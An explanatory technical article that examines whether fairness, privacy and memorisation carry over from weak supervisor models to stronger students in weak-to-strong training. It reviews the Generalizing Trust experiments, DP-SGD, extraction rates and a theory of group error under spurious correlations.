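# How fairness, privacy and memorisation carry over from weak supervisors to stronger models

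## What does it mean for fairness or privacy to carry over from a weak supervisor?

In weak-to-strong training, a less capable model, the weak supervisor, supplies the training labels for a more capable one, the strong student. Researchers expect that people will have to train very capable AI systems whose work they cannot fully check, and they mostly study weak-to-strong training as a stand-in for that problem. The method can also save money, because a small model can produce labels for less than it costs to collect correct ones. The student often ends up more accurate than its supervisor, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalisation.

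People want more from a model than accuracy. A bank may have made a small credit model treat men and women alike, and a hospital may have trained a small model in a way that limits what it can reveal about any patient. If either then uses its small model to train a large one, whether the large one keeps the property depends on what "keep" means and on which data we check.

### The procedure and its three datasets

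The standard version comes from OpenAI, where Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, described it in December of that year. It has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on examples with true labels. The result is the weak supervisor, and the examples are the supervisor's training set.
2. Run the supervisor on a separate batch of examples, the transfer set. Its outputs are the weak labels.
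3. Fine-tune a larger pretrained model on the transfer set with the weak labels. This is the strong student, and it gets no true labels in fine-tuning.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on true labels. This is the strong ceiling, a reference point for how well the larger model could do.

All three models are then tested on the same examples, which none of them trained on. For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half and had it label the other. They kept related questions in the same half so that the supervisor would not label near-copies of what it had trained on. The weak labels for these tasks were soft, meaning that they gave the supervisor's probability for each answer. For chess puzzles, they used 50,000 puzzles for the supervisor, another 50,000 for the student and 5,000 for testing. The weak labels for chess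 were hard, meaning that each gave only the single move the supervisor predicted.

| Dataset | Labels in training | Model that trains on it | What one can check on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's training set | True labels | Weak supervisor | Whether the supervisor, or later the student, reveals these records |
| Transfer set | Weak labels | Strong student | Whether the student reveals these records |
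| Test set | None | No model | Accuracy and fairness |

Fairness and accuracy concern new cases, so they should be measured on the test set. Privacy concerns the records used in training, and weak-to-strong training has two sets of these: the supervisor's training set and the transfer set, on which the student is trained. *Generalizing Trust* (Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the one direct test of fairness and privacy in this setting, measured the supervisor's leakage on the supervisor's training set and the student's leakage on the transfer set. The two sets do not overlap, so the two privacy numbers describe different people's records. Neither number measures how much the student reveals about the supervisor's training set, which the student never saw. Both models also retain what they learned in pretraining, from text outside the test set and both training sets.

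### How much accuracy carries over

Burns and colleagues summarise a run in one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

where each term is that model's accuracy on the test set. With a supervisor at 60%, a student at 70% and a ceiling at 80%, PGR is 0.5. A student no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, write the same ratio with errors in place of accuracies, which is the more convenient form for fairness and privacy measures, where lower is also better.

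In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. On reward modelling (predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer), students usually recovered only about 10%. Adding a loss term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the weak labels, raised recovery on the language tasks to nearly 80%.

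Burns and colleagues explain the effect as elicitation, in which the weak labels only have to draw out what the large model already learned about the task in pretraining. This account also implies that a student that fitted unlimited weak labels perfectly would copy its supervisor, mistakes included, and have a PGR of 0. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds a related effect in linear regression, where a student with a finite number of weak labels cannot reproduce the supervisor exactly.

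Accuracy transfer has improved a lot since then. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict, from the supervisor's internal activations, whether a weak label is right, and keep only the labels the network rates highest. Across five multiple-choice benchmarks, a supervisor with 0.6 billion parameters averaged 52.6% accuracy. A 14-billion-parameter student trained on its filtered labels averaged 87.1%, against 87.0% for the same model trained on true labels. The method needs true labels from a related dataset to train the filter, and it does not always match training on true labels. On chess puzzles with a different model family, the largest student reached 41.5% with filtered labels and 54.5% with true labels.

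The results also depend heavily on the baseline. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report "recovery", which measures improvement from the untrained student's score, while PGR measures it from the supervisor's. The untrained 14-billion-parameter model already scored 79.4%, which would give it a PGR of about 0.78. Training on unfiltered weak labels raised its score to 86.0%, a recovery of 87% and a PGR of 0.97.

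Automated research has also raised PGR. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude that searched for better methods for five days and reached a PGR of 0.97 on a chat-preference task. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 after a week of tuning earlier methods. The best method from the Claude copies also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but it gave no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training. A high PGR on one pair of small models is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on another pair.

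### Measures of fairness

The two common measures concern a classifier $f$ that answers yes (1) or no (0), and a protected attribute $a$, such as sex, with two values. Demographic parity asks for equal rates of yes. The demographic parity difference is the size of the departure from it:

$$\text{DPD} = \left|\,P(f(x)=1 \mid a=1) - P(f(x)=1 \mid a=0)\,\right|$$

If a model predicts a high income for 30% of men and 20% of women, the difference is 0.10. The formula does not use the true answer $y$.

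Equalised odds does take the true answer into account. It requires

$$P(f(x)=1 \mid a=1, y) = P(f(x)=1 \mid a=0, y) \quad \text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1,$$

that is, equal false positive rates and equal true positive rates. A model that identifies 80% of the high-earning men but only 60% of the high-earning women violates it, whatever its overall rates of yes.

Demographic parity and equalised odds can conflict sharply. Suppose that 30% of the men in a dataset have a high income and 10% of the women do. A perfect predictor satisfies equalised odds exactly but has a demographic parity difference of 0.20, and bringing that difference to zero requires misclassifying some people. So calling a supervisor "fair" means little without naming the measure.

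Theoretical work often uses a third quantity, group risk disparity. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) defines it as the absolute difference between the student's excess risk on the majority and minority groups, where excess risk is average error above the lowest achievable. A student with an excess risk of 2 points on the majority group and 9 on the minority group has a disparity of 7 points.

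### Measures of privacy and memorisation

Differential privacy is a property of a training procedure, and it comes with a proof. Take two datasets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in one record. A randomised training procedure $\mathcal{A}$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$P(\mathcal{A}(D_1) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon} \, P(\mathcal{A}(D_2) \in S) + \delta.$$

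A small $\varepsilon$ means one person's record can hardly change the chance of any result, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, a result that had a 1% chance without your record has at most about a 2.7% chance with it. The usual way to get such a guarantee is DP-SGD, a variant of ordinary gradient training that caps each example's influence on each update, averages the capped contributions and adds random noise to the average.

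In a membership inference attack, the attacker has a record and tries to tell from a finished model's outputs whether that record was in the training data. A simple attack guesses "yes" whenever the model's error on the record is below a threshold, because models tend to do better on examples they have trained on. If the attack flags 60% of members and 50% of non-members, it has a 10-point advantage over guessing. Differential privacy limits every attack of this kind, including those not yet invented. With $\varepsilon = 1$, an attack that flags a record 1% of the time when it was not in the training data can flag it at most about 2.7% of the time when it was.

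Memorisation is more specific, since the model reproduces the training text itself. Pawelczyk and colleagues test it on Enron emails, which contain phone numbers and other personal details. They give the model the start of an email, let it generate $k$ tokens (words or pieces of words), and compute the extraction rate as the fraction of those tokens that match the real continuation. If 5 of 20 generated tokens match, the rate is 25%. Other researchers count an example as memorised only when the whole continuation matches, so they would score this output zero.

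### Three things "carry over" can mean

In the weakest sense, fairness or privacy carries over if the student is about as fair or as private as its supervisor. For example, if the supervisor has a demographic parity difference of 0.05, the student's would also be about 0.05.

In a more demanding sense, modelled on the accuracy result, fairness or privacy carries over only if the student is *better* than the supervisor. Pawelczyk and colleagues define weak-to-strong trustworthiness this way, as a trend in which the student is more trustworthy than the supervisor and the strong ceiling is more trustworthy than the student. A student exactly as fair as its supervisor does not qualify, so a student may get a "no" in their results even if it kept all of its supervisor's fairness.

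Their definition also needs a ceiling, and the right ceiling for fairness is not obvious. Burns and colleagues could use the strong model trained on true labels, because accuracy is measured against those labels. But training on true labels does not in itself promote demographic parity. Pawelczyk and colleagues therefore train strong models on true labels with safeguards of varying strength and pick the one with the best trade-off between the property and task performance. This is reasonable, but it makes the ceiling partly a matter of judgement.

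In the last sense, privacy or fairness carries over if the supervisor's formal guarantee still holds for the student, so this sense applies only when the supervisor had a proven guarantee. Comparing measurements of the two models cannot show whether the guarantee holds, because that depends on which records it covers. If the supervisor was trained with DP-SGD, the guarantee covers the supervisor's training set but not the transfer set. A student could therefore inherit a valid guarantee for the training set and still reproduce records from the transfer set. A student with no guarantee may also resist every attack that researchers try, just as well as its supervisor did.

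### Why accuracy settles none of these

Suppose a test set has 100 men and 100 women. The supervisor gets 80 of each right. The student gets 95 of the men and 75 of the women right, so its overall accuracy is 85%. Against a ceiling of 90%, its PGR is 0.5, which is a success by the usual standard. But the accuracy gap between the groups has grown from 0 to 20 points, and the student is less accurate for women than the supervisor was.

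The supervisor's accuracy is no better a guide, because students inherit some kinds of error but not others. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Since a student can be more or less accurate than its supervisor, we can hardly use the supervisor's accuracy to predict how the student's errors are distributed across groups.

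Methods that raise accuracy could widen the gap between groups. For example, a filter that keeps only the labels most likely to be right will tend to discard more examples from whichever group the supervisor labels less accurately. Uzunoğlu and colleagues raise this possibility and leave it to future work.

Fairness can also conflict more directly with weak-to-strong generalisation. When groups' true rates differ, a supervisor can satisfy demographic parity only by giving some labels that differ from the true ones. Measured by accuracy, those labels are mistakes. Weak-to-strong generalisation is valuable because the student corrects its supervisor's mistakes, but a student that does this well might undo the parity adjustments along with the real errors. Whether this happens in practice is an empirical question and probably depends on how easily the student can learn the pattern in the adjusted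 labels.

Test accuracy doesn't show how much a student leaks about its training data. Accuracy is measured on the test set, which no model trained on, while leakage concerns the records that a model did train on. Two students with identical test scores can therefore differ greatly in how much of the transfer set they reproduce. A test score also can't confirm an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ guarantee, because the definition compares the distribution of models that training could produce with a given record to the distribution without it, and a finished student is a single draw from one of those distributions.

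## What happened when fairness and privacy were tested in weak-to-strong training?

In *Generalizing Trust*, Pawelczyk and colleagues tested fairness, privacy and two kinds of robustness in weak-to-strong training. Their main findings were that the student became fairer than its supervisor only when both models had a fairness safeguard, and that it was never more private than its supervisor. When only the supervisor was protected, as with the bank or the hospital imagined earlier, the student was somewhat fairer than it would otherwise have been, but hardly any more private.

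Pawelczyk and colleagues posted their preprint on 31 December 2024. The study then appeared at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML in 2025 and, in July 2026, at ACL, the main conference on computational linguistics, with Lillian Sun now first author. The abstracts report the same findings but word the question differently. In the preprint, Pawelczyk and colleagues ask whether a stronger model can "inherit" trustworthiness from a weaker one. In the workshop and ACL versions, they ask whether it can "enhance" trustworthiness. The later wording fits the experiments better, because the study counts a property as transferred only if the stronger model improves on its supervisor. The ACL abstract also gives a more practical motive, that true labels are often out of reach in high-stakes fields. The details and numbers below come from the preprint.

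### Models, tasks and training strategies

Pythia is a family of open language models in a wide range of sizes, which makes it convenient for comparing small models with large ones. In the main experiments, a model with 14 million parameters supervised one with 410 million. For some properties, Pawelczyk and colleagues also tried a supervisor with 70 million parameters and students with 1 billion and 6.9 billion. These are very small models by current standards. The supervisor in Uzunoğlu and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments had 600 million parameters, more than the main student here.

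The fairness experiments used Adult, a dataset of 48,842 records from the 1994 US census with 14 attributes each. The models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the protected attribute is sex. Each prediction comes from a classification head, a small extra layer that turns a language model's internal state into a choice between classes.

To test privacy, the researchers used a collection of more than 600,000 emails written by Enron employees. The emails contain phone numbers, credit card numbers and Social Security numbers, so a model that reproduces them can do harm. The researchers randomly selected 10,000 data points for fine-tuning. In this test the models write text instead of choosing a class, which causes some problems later.

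The two robustness tasks serve mainly as a comparison. One tests a sentiment classifier on sentences in an unfamiliar style, for instance with Shakespearean words in place of modern ones. The other uses AdvGLUE++, a benchmark of six language tasks in which an attacker has altered the inputs with typos or near-synonyms to make a model fail. Both measure accuracy on the altered inputs.

For each property they trained the models in three ways:

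- No safeguard: both models train only for the task, as in Burns and colleagues' original procedure.
- Supervisor only: the supervisor trains with a safeguard, and an ordinary student then trains on its labels.
- Both models: the student trains on the protected supervisor's labels and has a safeguard of its own.

The study did not test a safeguard on the student alone, so it does not show how much of the student's gain came from its supervisor's safeguard and how much came from its own.

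### How the safeguards work

The fairness safeguard adds a penalty to the training loss. For $N$ people, with $\ell$ as the ordinary prediction loss and $\bar a$ as the share of people with $a = 1$, the supervisor minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\ell(f(x_i), y_i) + \lambda\,(a_i - \bar a)\,f(x_i)\Big].$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much fairness counts relative to accuracy. Averaged over everyone, the penalty is the covariance between the protected attribute and the model's output, and a little algebra turns it into

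$$\lambda\,\bar a(1-\bar a)\,(m_1 - m_0),$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the model's average outputs for the two groups. Suppose that half the people are men, that $a = 1$ stands for men, and that the model gives men an average score of 0.30 and women 0.20. The penalty is then $\lambda \times 0.25 \times 0.10$, or $0.025\lambda$. Training can lower it by bringing the two averages together.

As printed, though, the penalty can be negative. If the model overshoots and gives women 0.30 and men 0.20, the penalty becomes $-0.025\lambda$, which lowers the loss further, although the demographic parity difference may be as large as before. The formula therefore rewards pushing past equality, and only the prediction loss limits this. The sign of the penalty also depends on which group is labelled 1. If $a = 1$ stood for women, the penalty would start out negative and training would widen the gap. Taking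 the absolute value or square of the covariance would fix both problems. Since fairness did improve in the experiments, Pawelczyk and colleagues presumably either used a suitable coding and a moderate $\lambda$, or ran code with an absolute value that the formula omits.

The student's penalty is the same, with weak labels in place of true ones. It requires the sex of each person in the transfer set but not their true income, so it suits cases where true labels are missing. A penalty for equalised odds would be harder to apply in those cases, because equalised odds compares people who have the same true label.

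The privacy safeguard is DP-SGD, which caps the length of each example's gradient (the change to the model computed from that example). The preprint's formula for the cap appears to contain a misprint. It multiplies each gradient $g$ by $\max(1, C/\|g\|)$, where $C$ is the cap and $\|g\|$ is the gradient's length. With $C = 1$, this would leave a gradient of length 5 unchanged and lengthen one of 0.1 to 1, but differential privacy requires an upper limit on each example's influence. The correct factor is $\min(1, C/\|g\|)$, which shrinks the gradient of length 5 to 1 and leaves the shorter one unchanged. A standard implementation would use the correct factor, so the misprint probably did not affect the results.

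A more serious gap is that the preprint's text does not give the $\varepsilon$ used for the main privacy results, so we cannot tell whether the supervisor had a strong privacy guarantee or a very weak one. The text does give the settings for robustness. For unfamiliar styles, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 was added to the word representations, and for adversarial attacks, altered examples had a weight of 0.3.

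The students come in two versions. The naive student simply fits the weak labels. The other uses a form of the confidence loss from Burns and colleagues, which in simplified notation is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\ell\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\ell\big(f(x), \hat f(x)\big).$$

Here $f_w(x)$ is the weak label and $\hat f(x)$ is the student's own prediction, rounded to a definite answer. Suppose the supervisor gives a 40% chance of high income, the student gives 70%, and $\alpha$ is 0.25. The student's prediction rounds to 100%, and with the usual cross-entropy loss the two terms together pull it towards $0.75 \times 40\% + 0.25 \times 100\% = 55\%$. The naive loss would pull it towards 40%. A small $\alpha$ lets the student's prediction differ somewhat from the weak label, while at $\alpha = 1$ the loss would not use the weak label at all. Results got worse as $\alpha$ rose towards 1, and the researchers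 settled on maximum values of $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.3. They left this loss out of the email task because it does not apply to free text.

### What counts as success

For each property and strategy, Pawelczyk and colleagues check whether the results fall in the order their definition requires, with the supervisor least trustworthy, the student in between and the strong ceiling most trustworthy. The results below are for the 14-million-parameter supervisor and the 410-million-parameter student.

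| Property | No safeguard | Supervisor only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | No | No | Yes |
| Robustness to unfamiliar style | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robustness to adversarial changes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Privacy | No | No | No |

The student can improve even where this table shows "no". Adversarial robustness goes from "yes" to "no" when the supervisor gets a safeguard, although the student became more robust. The supervisor improved by more, from 71% to 78% accuracy on altered inputs, so the student no longer beat it. The student also improved in the fairness row, where the table shows "no" under "supervisor only".

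A "yes" also needs careful interpretation, at least in the last column, where the student has its own safeguard and can pass the test without inheriting anything. It may have become fairer than its supervisor because the same penalty works better on a larger model. The preprint's introduction describes strong models as retaining and amplifying fairness and robustness when both models have safeguards. "Amplify" fits the ordering of the results, but the experiments don't establish that the student's fairness came from its supervisor.

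The robustness rows also make weak-to-strong transfer look more general than it probably is. The researchers were surprised that robustness improved from supervisor to student with no safeguard at all. But robustness here is accuracy on harder inputs, scored against true answers, and larger pretrained models usually do better on those. We would expect much the same from ordinary weak-to-strong generalisation. When only the supervisor had a safeguard, for example, it scored 72% on unfamiliar styles and its students scored 75%. Demographic parity and privacy are different, because there is no particular reason to expect a model that understands the task better to treat groups equally or forget its training data.

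Even the robustness pattern was not fully stable. With a 70-million-parameter supervisor, the students no longer showed the expected gain in adversarial robustness when both models had safeguards. The appendix describes the trends as consistent across model sizes, which was true for fairness and unfamiliar styles but not for adversarial robustness.

### Fairness: partial inheritance from the supervisor

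With no safeguard, the student was about as unfair as its supervisor, and its extra capacity neither widened nor closed the gap between men and women. This counts as a transfer of unfairness in the weakest sense, which only requires the student to match its supervisor.

The "supervisor only" strategy is the most informative test of whether fairness passes through the labels. Both versions of the student were fairer than they had been with an ordinary supervisor, although neither had a fairness penalty of its own. Some of the supervisor's improvement must have passed through the labels, since nothing else had changed. The student therefore did not undo all of the supervisor's adjustments for demographic parity, as a student good at correcting its supervisor's mistakes might have done. Pawelczyk and colleagues show the size of the effect only in a plot and discuss it only as a failure of the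 ordering, although a bank in this position would most want to know how much of the supervisor's improvement reached the student.

With the penalty on both models, the naive student was fairer than its supervisor, and the student with the confidence loss was fairer still. The second result is a little odd, because the confidence loss gives the student more freedom to depart from the fair supervisor's labels, which might be expected to weaken the transfer. The student's own penalty may account for much of its fairness, but this is a guess, because no run put the penalty on the student alone.

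Unfairness fell by up to 60%, or 3 percentage points, while accuracy fell by only 1.5 points at most. If the 60% and the 3 points describe the same comparison, the demographic parity difference fell from about 5 points to about 2. In a group of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the model would at first have predicted high incomes for about 50 more men than women, and afterwards for about 20 more. This is a worthwhile change, but the initial gap was small, and the result may not hold where the gap is much larger and the model has to give up more correct predictions to close it.

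The fairness result held for both supervisor sizes, with both the 410-million and the 1-billion-parameter student, and across a range of penalty strengths. It also held when the 14-million-parameter model supervised one with 6.9 billion parameters, almost 500 times its size. For this largest student, results across fairness and the two kinds of robustness were inconsistent when only the supervisor had a safeguard, but consistent when both models did.

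The researchers also tried equalised odds, with the same outcome, but they report only the true positive rates. For the Adult dataset, they compared how often the model correctly identified high-earning men and high-earning women. A model could identify both groups equally well and still wrongly predict high incomes for men more often than for women.

These results come from one dataset and one protected attribute. The dataset, Adult, is a table of census records used to predict the answer to a yes-or-no question, and bias in a chatbot's written answers could behave quite differently. The preprint reports that the students' improvement over their supervisors is statistically significant, but does not name the test or state how many runs each average covers. In their worked example, on adversarial robustness, the researchers chose the safeguard's strength by its results on the test subset,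 which they also used for the final evaluation. This tends to make results look somewhat better than they are. If they chose the fairness penalty in the same way, the 60% is probably a bit optimistic.

### Privacy: little benefit from a protected supervisor

The extraction rates below are shares of generated tokens that match the real email.

| Safeguard | Supervisor's extraction rate | Student's extraction rate | Difference |
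|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 45% | 27 points |
| Supervisor only | 14% | 44% | 30 points |
| Both models | 14% | 26% | 12 points |

Training the supervisor with DP-SGD cut the share of its emails that it reproduced by about a fifth, but cut the student's share by only about a fiftieth. Using DP-SGD on the student as well brought the student's share down to two fifths below its original level. Nearly all of the student's improvement therefore came from applying DP-SGD to the student itself, and it still reproduced almost twice as large a share of its emails as the supervisor did.

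Pawelczyk and colleagues attribute this to model size and training data. Larger models memorise more of what they train on, other things being equal, and the student trains on the transfer set, which the supervisor's guarantee does not cover. On this account, there was little reason to expect the first safeguard to lower the student's rate much, and the fall from 45% to 44% is no evidence that the guarantee failed, since neither rate concerns the supervisor's own training emails.

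The privacy row of the verdict table is even less informative than these numbers. To pass, the student must be more private than the supervisor, and the ceiling must be more private than the student. The researchers report that the ceiling was no more private than the supervisor, so no student could have passed, even with an extraction rate of 5%. The cross for privacy is therefore partly a result of the choice of ceiling, and the fall in extraction rate from 45% to 26% is a better summary of what happened.

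The choice of test data also complicates the comparison with the ceiling. The researchers tested both the supervisor and the ceiling on the supervisor's training set, but tested the student on the transfer set. If the emails in one set were more repetitive, with more standard signatures and forwarded notices, the models tested on that set would score higher for reasons unrelated to training. If the split was random, as it may well have been, such differences should be small across thousands of emails. They are unlikely to explain a jump from 18% to 45%, but they could easily account for a difference of a point or two.

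A second measure, membership inference, also found that the students did not become more private than their supervisors. Membership inference does not require a model to reproduce any text, so the result does not depend entirely on how one counts matching tokens. The same dataset limitation still applies.

The privacy experiments also covered a narrower range of models than the fairness experiments. DP-SGD has to handle each example's gradient separately, which takes so much memory that the researchers did not train the 1-billion-parameter models with it. The 6.9-billion-parameter student needed several graphics processors, which their DP-SGD setup did not support. The largest student therefore had 410 million parameters. If memorisation grows with size, as the researchers argue, larger students would probably leak more, but the study did not measure how much more.

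### What did the student read in the email task?

In the income task, the student clearly trains on a person's record and the supervisor's prediction. An email has no such label, so "the supervisor's output" could mean several things. Pawelczyk and colleagues use the same notation for every task, pairing each input with the supervisor's output, and do not specify what the pair contains in the email task.

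They may have given the supervisor the start of each email in the transfer set, had it write the rest, and trained the student on the result. Their remark that the email task was the only one with free text generation suggests this. But then the student would not have seen the real continuations in fine-tuning, and the test compares its output to those. The unprotected supervisor matched only 18% of the tokens even for emails it had trained on, and it presumably did no better on new ones. A student trained on such text seems unlikely to reach 45% unless much of the match came from somewhere else.

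Alternatively, the student may have trained on the real emails, perhaps with the supervisor's prediction for each next word as the target. This fits better with the researchers' explanation, which treats the transfer set as text that the larger model could have memorised. If the targets included the real next words, the 45% is ordinary memorisation by a larger model and has little to do with the supervisor, so noise in the supervisor's training could hardly have lowered it.

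Pretraining is another possible source of matches. Pythia's developers pretrained it on the Pile, a large public collection of text that includes the Enron emails. Both models may therefore have been trained on these messages before the experiment, and the larger one would probably have retained more of them. The privacy guarantee from using DP-SGD in fine-tuning does not cover what a model learned in pretraining. Some matches will also come from text that any competent model could predict, such as email headers and stock phrases. The preprint does not report an extraction rate for each model before fine-tuning, which would have shown how much of the 18% and the 45% was already present.

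This uncertainty matters most for the "supervisor only" result. If the student trained on continuations written by the supervisor, the fall from 45% to 44% suggests that most of the matching text did not come from the supervisor. If it trained on real emails, the fall only confirms that a safeguard on one model does not protect data given to another. The further fall to 26%, when the student also got a safeguard, is easier to interpret because only the student's training changed. A good part of the student's leakage probably arose in its own fine-tuning, although the added noise may also have made the student worse at guessing ordinary text.

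## When does a stronger model copy errors that fall unevenly on groups?

On the Adult census data, a student with no safeguard ended up about as unfair as its supervisor. Theory suggests that a strong student copies the supervisor's errors that its own features can express and filters out the rest, so whether it inherits a gap between groups depends on what kind of error produced the gap. The outcome also depends on how common each group is in the supervisor's training set and in the transfer set.

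### How a student filters out errors

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved an early version of this idea. They study regression, where a model predicts a number and its error is the average squared difference from the truth. The student keeps its pretrained features fixed and trains only a final layer on top of them, so training amounts to picking one function from the set that the final layer can produce. Write $f^*$ for the truth, $f_w$ for the supervisor, $f_s$ for the student and $d$ for the average squared difference between two functions. If the student's set contains the truth and is convex (any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in it), then

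$$d(f_s, f^*) \le d(f_w, f^*) - d(f_s, f_w).$$

The last term is the misfit, which measures how far the trained student's predictions are from the weak labels. The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least this amount. If the supervisor's error is 5 and the misfit is 2, the student's error is at most 3.

The proof is geometric. Training on weak labels moves the student to the point closest to the supervisor in the set of functions it can represent, and the truth is also in this set. Because the set is convex, the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at a right angle or wider, and the inequality follows from Pythagoras' theorem. The student's remaining disagreement with the supervisor is error that the student can't represent.

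In simulations and on three datasets of molecular properties, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain almost exactly equalled the misfit. They also note that Burns and colleagues saw gains grow with disagreement in language models. The result does not cover classification. Disagreement is also a good sign only if the student has better features than its supervisor. When the simulations gave both models very little pretraining data, the smaller model learned better features than the larger one, and the misfit then matched the accuracy that the larger model lost.

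Li and Cai drop the assumption that the student can express the truth. They split the supervisor's error into a part the student can express, $e_\parallel$, and a part it cannot, $e_\perp$. For a student that finds the best fit to the weak labels,

$$\text{supervisor's error} = \|e_\parallel\|^2 + \|e_\perp\|^2, \qquad \text{student's error} = A + \|e_\parallel\|^2,$$

where $A$ is the error the student would have even with true labels. This explains their two cases with equally accurate supervisors. In both, the supervisors' average error of 5 consists of one part of size 4 and one of size 1, and $A$ is 2. If the student cannot express the larger part, its error is 2 + 1 = 3. If it can express the larger part but not the smaller, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, and it does worse than the supervisors.

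These results concern average error, which filtering can lower while raising the error for one group. Suppose that a minority makes up 10% of the data, and that the supervisor is right about the minority but predicts 2 too high for everyone else. If the student can represent the truth plus a constant error, but not an error that differs between the groups, it learns to predict 1.8 too high for everyone. The average squared error falls from 3.6 to 3.24, as the theorem requires, but the minority's rises from 0 to 3.24.

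Filtering can also help the minority. If the supervisor's predictions are correct for the majority but 2 too low for the minority, the same student learns to predict 0.2 too low for everyone. The minority's squared error falls from 4 to 0.04, and the majority's rises from 0 to 0.04.

In both examples, a student that can tell the groups apart would copy the supervisor's errors exactly. This is a concern for large pretrained models, which can often infer a person's sex or age from other details. The abilities that make a student strong may also make it better at copying errors specific to one group.

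The filter also depends on how the student trains. Wu and colleagues analyse students trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of many small updates. These students learn quickly along directions in which the data vary a lot and hardly change along the others, so they avoid much of the supervisor's noise in those other directions. Group membership varies less when one group is rare, so a student with little training might pick up group-specific errors more slowly on unbalanced data. This is an extrapolation, since their analysis does not cover groups.

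Filtering can also occur when the student is not the stronger model. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the limited number of weak labels acts as the filter even when supervisor and student have the same features and regularisation. The number of labels has to be small enough to keep out the supervisor's errors but large enough to let the correct signal through.

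### When the two datasets contain different shares of a minority

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, by Chenruo Liu, Yijun Dong and Qi Lei, adds groups to the theory. A spurious correlation is a pattern that helps prediction in the training data but isn't part of what the model should learn. For example, photographs of cows usually show pasture and those of camels usually show desert, so a classifier can do well by relying on the background, but it will then tend to fail on a cow in a desert. The typical photographs are the majority group and the atypical ones are the minority.

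The minority's share of the supervisor's training set, which Liu, Dong and Lei write as $\eta_\ell$, can easily differ from its share of the transfer set, $\eta_u$. A bank might train its small model on past customers and then have it label a more varied set of new applicants. The developer usually can't change $\eta_\ell$ by the time they train the student, but they can still choose $\eta_u$.

In this model of the problem, core features determine the true answer and work the same way in both groups, while group features have a different average in each group. Each pretrained model mixes the two kinds of features, so an error in what it learns about the core features can also vary with the group features. The stronger model mixes in no more group features than the weaker one, and usually fewer.

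The matrix $\Xi$ (xi) measures how similar the two models' group features are. If each model has a single group feature, $\Xi$ is a number $s$. At $s = 0$ the two features are unrelated within each group, and at $s = 1$ they are the same feature.

Both models can express the truth exactly, and with unlimited true labels the supervisor would learn it. All the error in this theory therefore comes from noise in a limited number of true labels. Write $g = 0$ for the majority and $g = 1$ for the minority. With ample transfer data, Theorem 1 gives the supervisor's excess error on group $g$ as

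$$C\left[\,p_T + \frac{(g-\eta_\ell)^2\,\|\mu_T\|^2}{\sigma_\xi^2}\right],$$

and Theorem 2 gives the student's as

$$C\left[\,1 + \|\Xi\|_F^2 + \frac{\|(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)\,\mu_T + (g-\eta_u)\,\Xi\mu_S\|^2}{\sigma_\xi^2}\right].$$

Here $\mu_T$ is the difference between the groups' averages on the supervisor's group features, $\mu_S$ is the same difference on the student's, and $\sigma_\xi^2$ is the spread of the group features within a group. The number $p_T$ is one more than the number of group features the supervisor uses, and $\|\Xi\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $\Xi$. The common factor $C$ is the noise in the true labels times the ratio of core features to labelled examples.

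The terms before the fractions are the same for both groups, so only the fractions can produce a gap. The supervisor's fraction grows with a group's distance from the average training example. If the minority makes up 10% of the supervisor's training set, that distance is 0.1 for the majority and 0.9 for the minority. The student's fraction combines the mismatch between the two datasets with a similarity-scaled version of the group's distance from the transfer set's average.

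Subtracting one group's error from the other's gives the group risk disparity. With ample transfer data, Corollary 1 reduces to

$$\Delta = \frac{C}{\sigma_\xi^2}\,\Big|\,2(\eta_\ell-\eta_u)\,\mu_T^\top\Xi\mu_S - (1-2\eta_u)\,\|\Xi\mu_S\|^2\Big|.$$

### Balancing only the transfer set can backfire

As a small example of the formula, suppose that each model has one group feature, that $\mu_T$, $\mu_S$ and $\sigma_\xi^2$ all equal 1, and that the minority makes up 10% of the supervisor's training set. The errors below are in units of $C$ and leave out the terms that are the same for both groups.

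| Model | Minority share of transfer set | Majority error | Minority error | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | n/a | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.8 |
| Student, $s = 0.5$ | 10% | 0.0025 | 0.2025 | 0.2 |
| Student, $s = 0.5$ | 50% | 0.0225 | 0.4225 | 0.4 |
| Student, $s = 0$ | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Student, $s = 0$ | 50% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |

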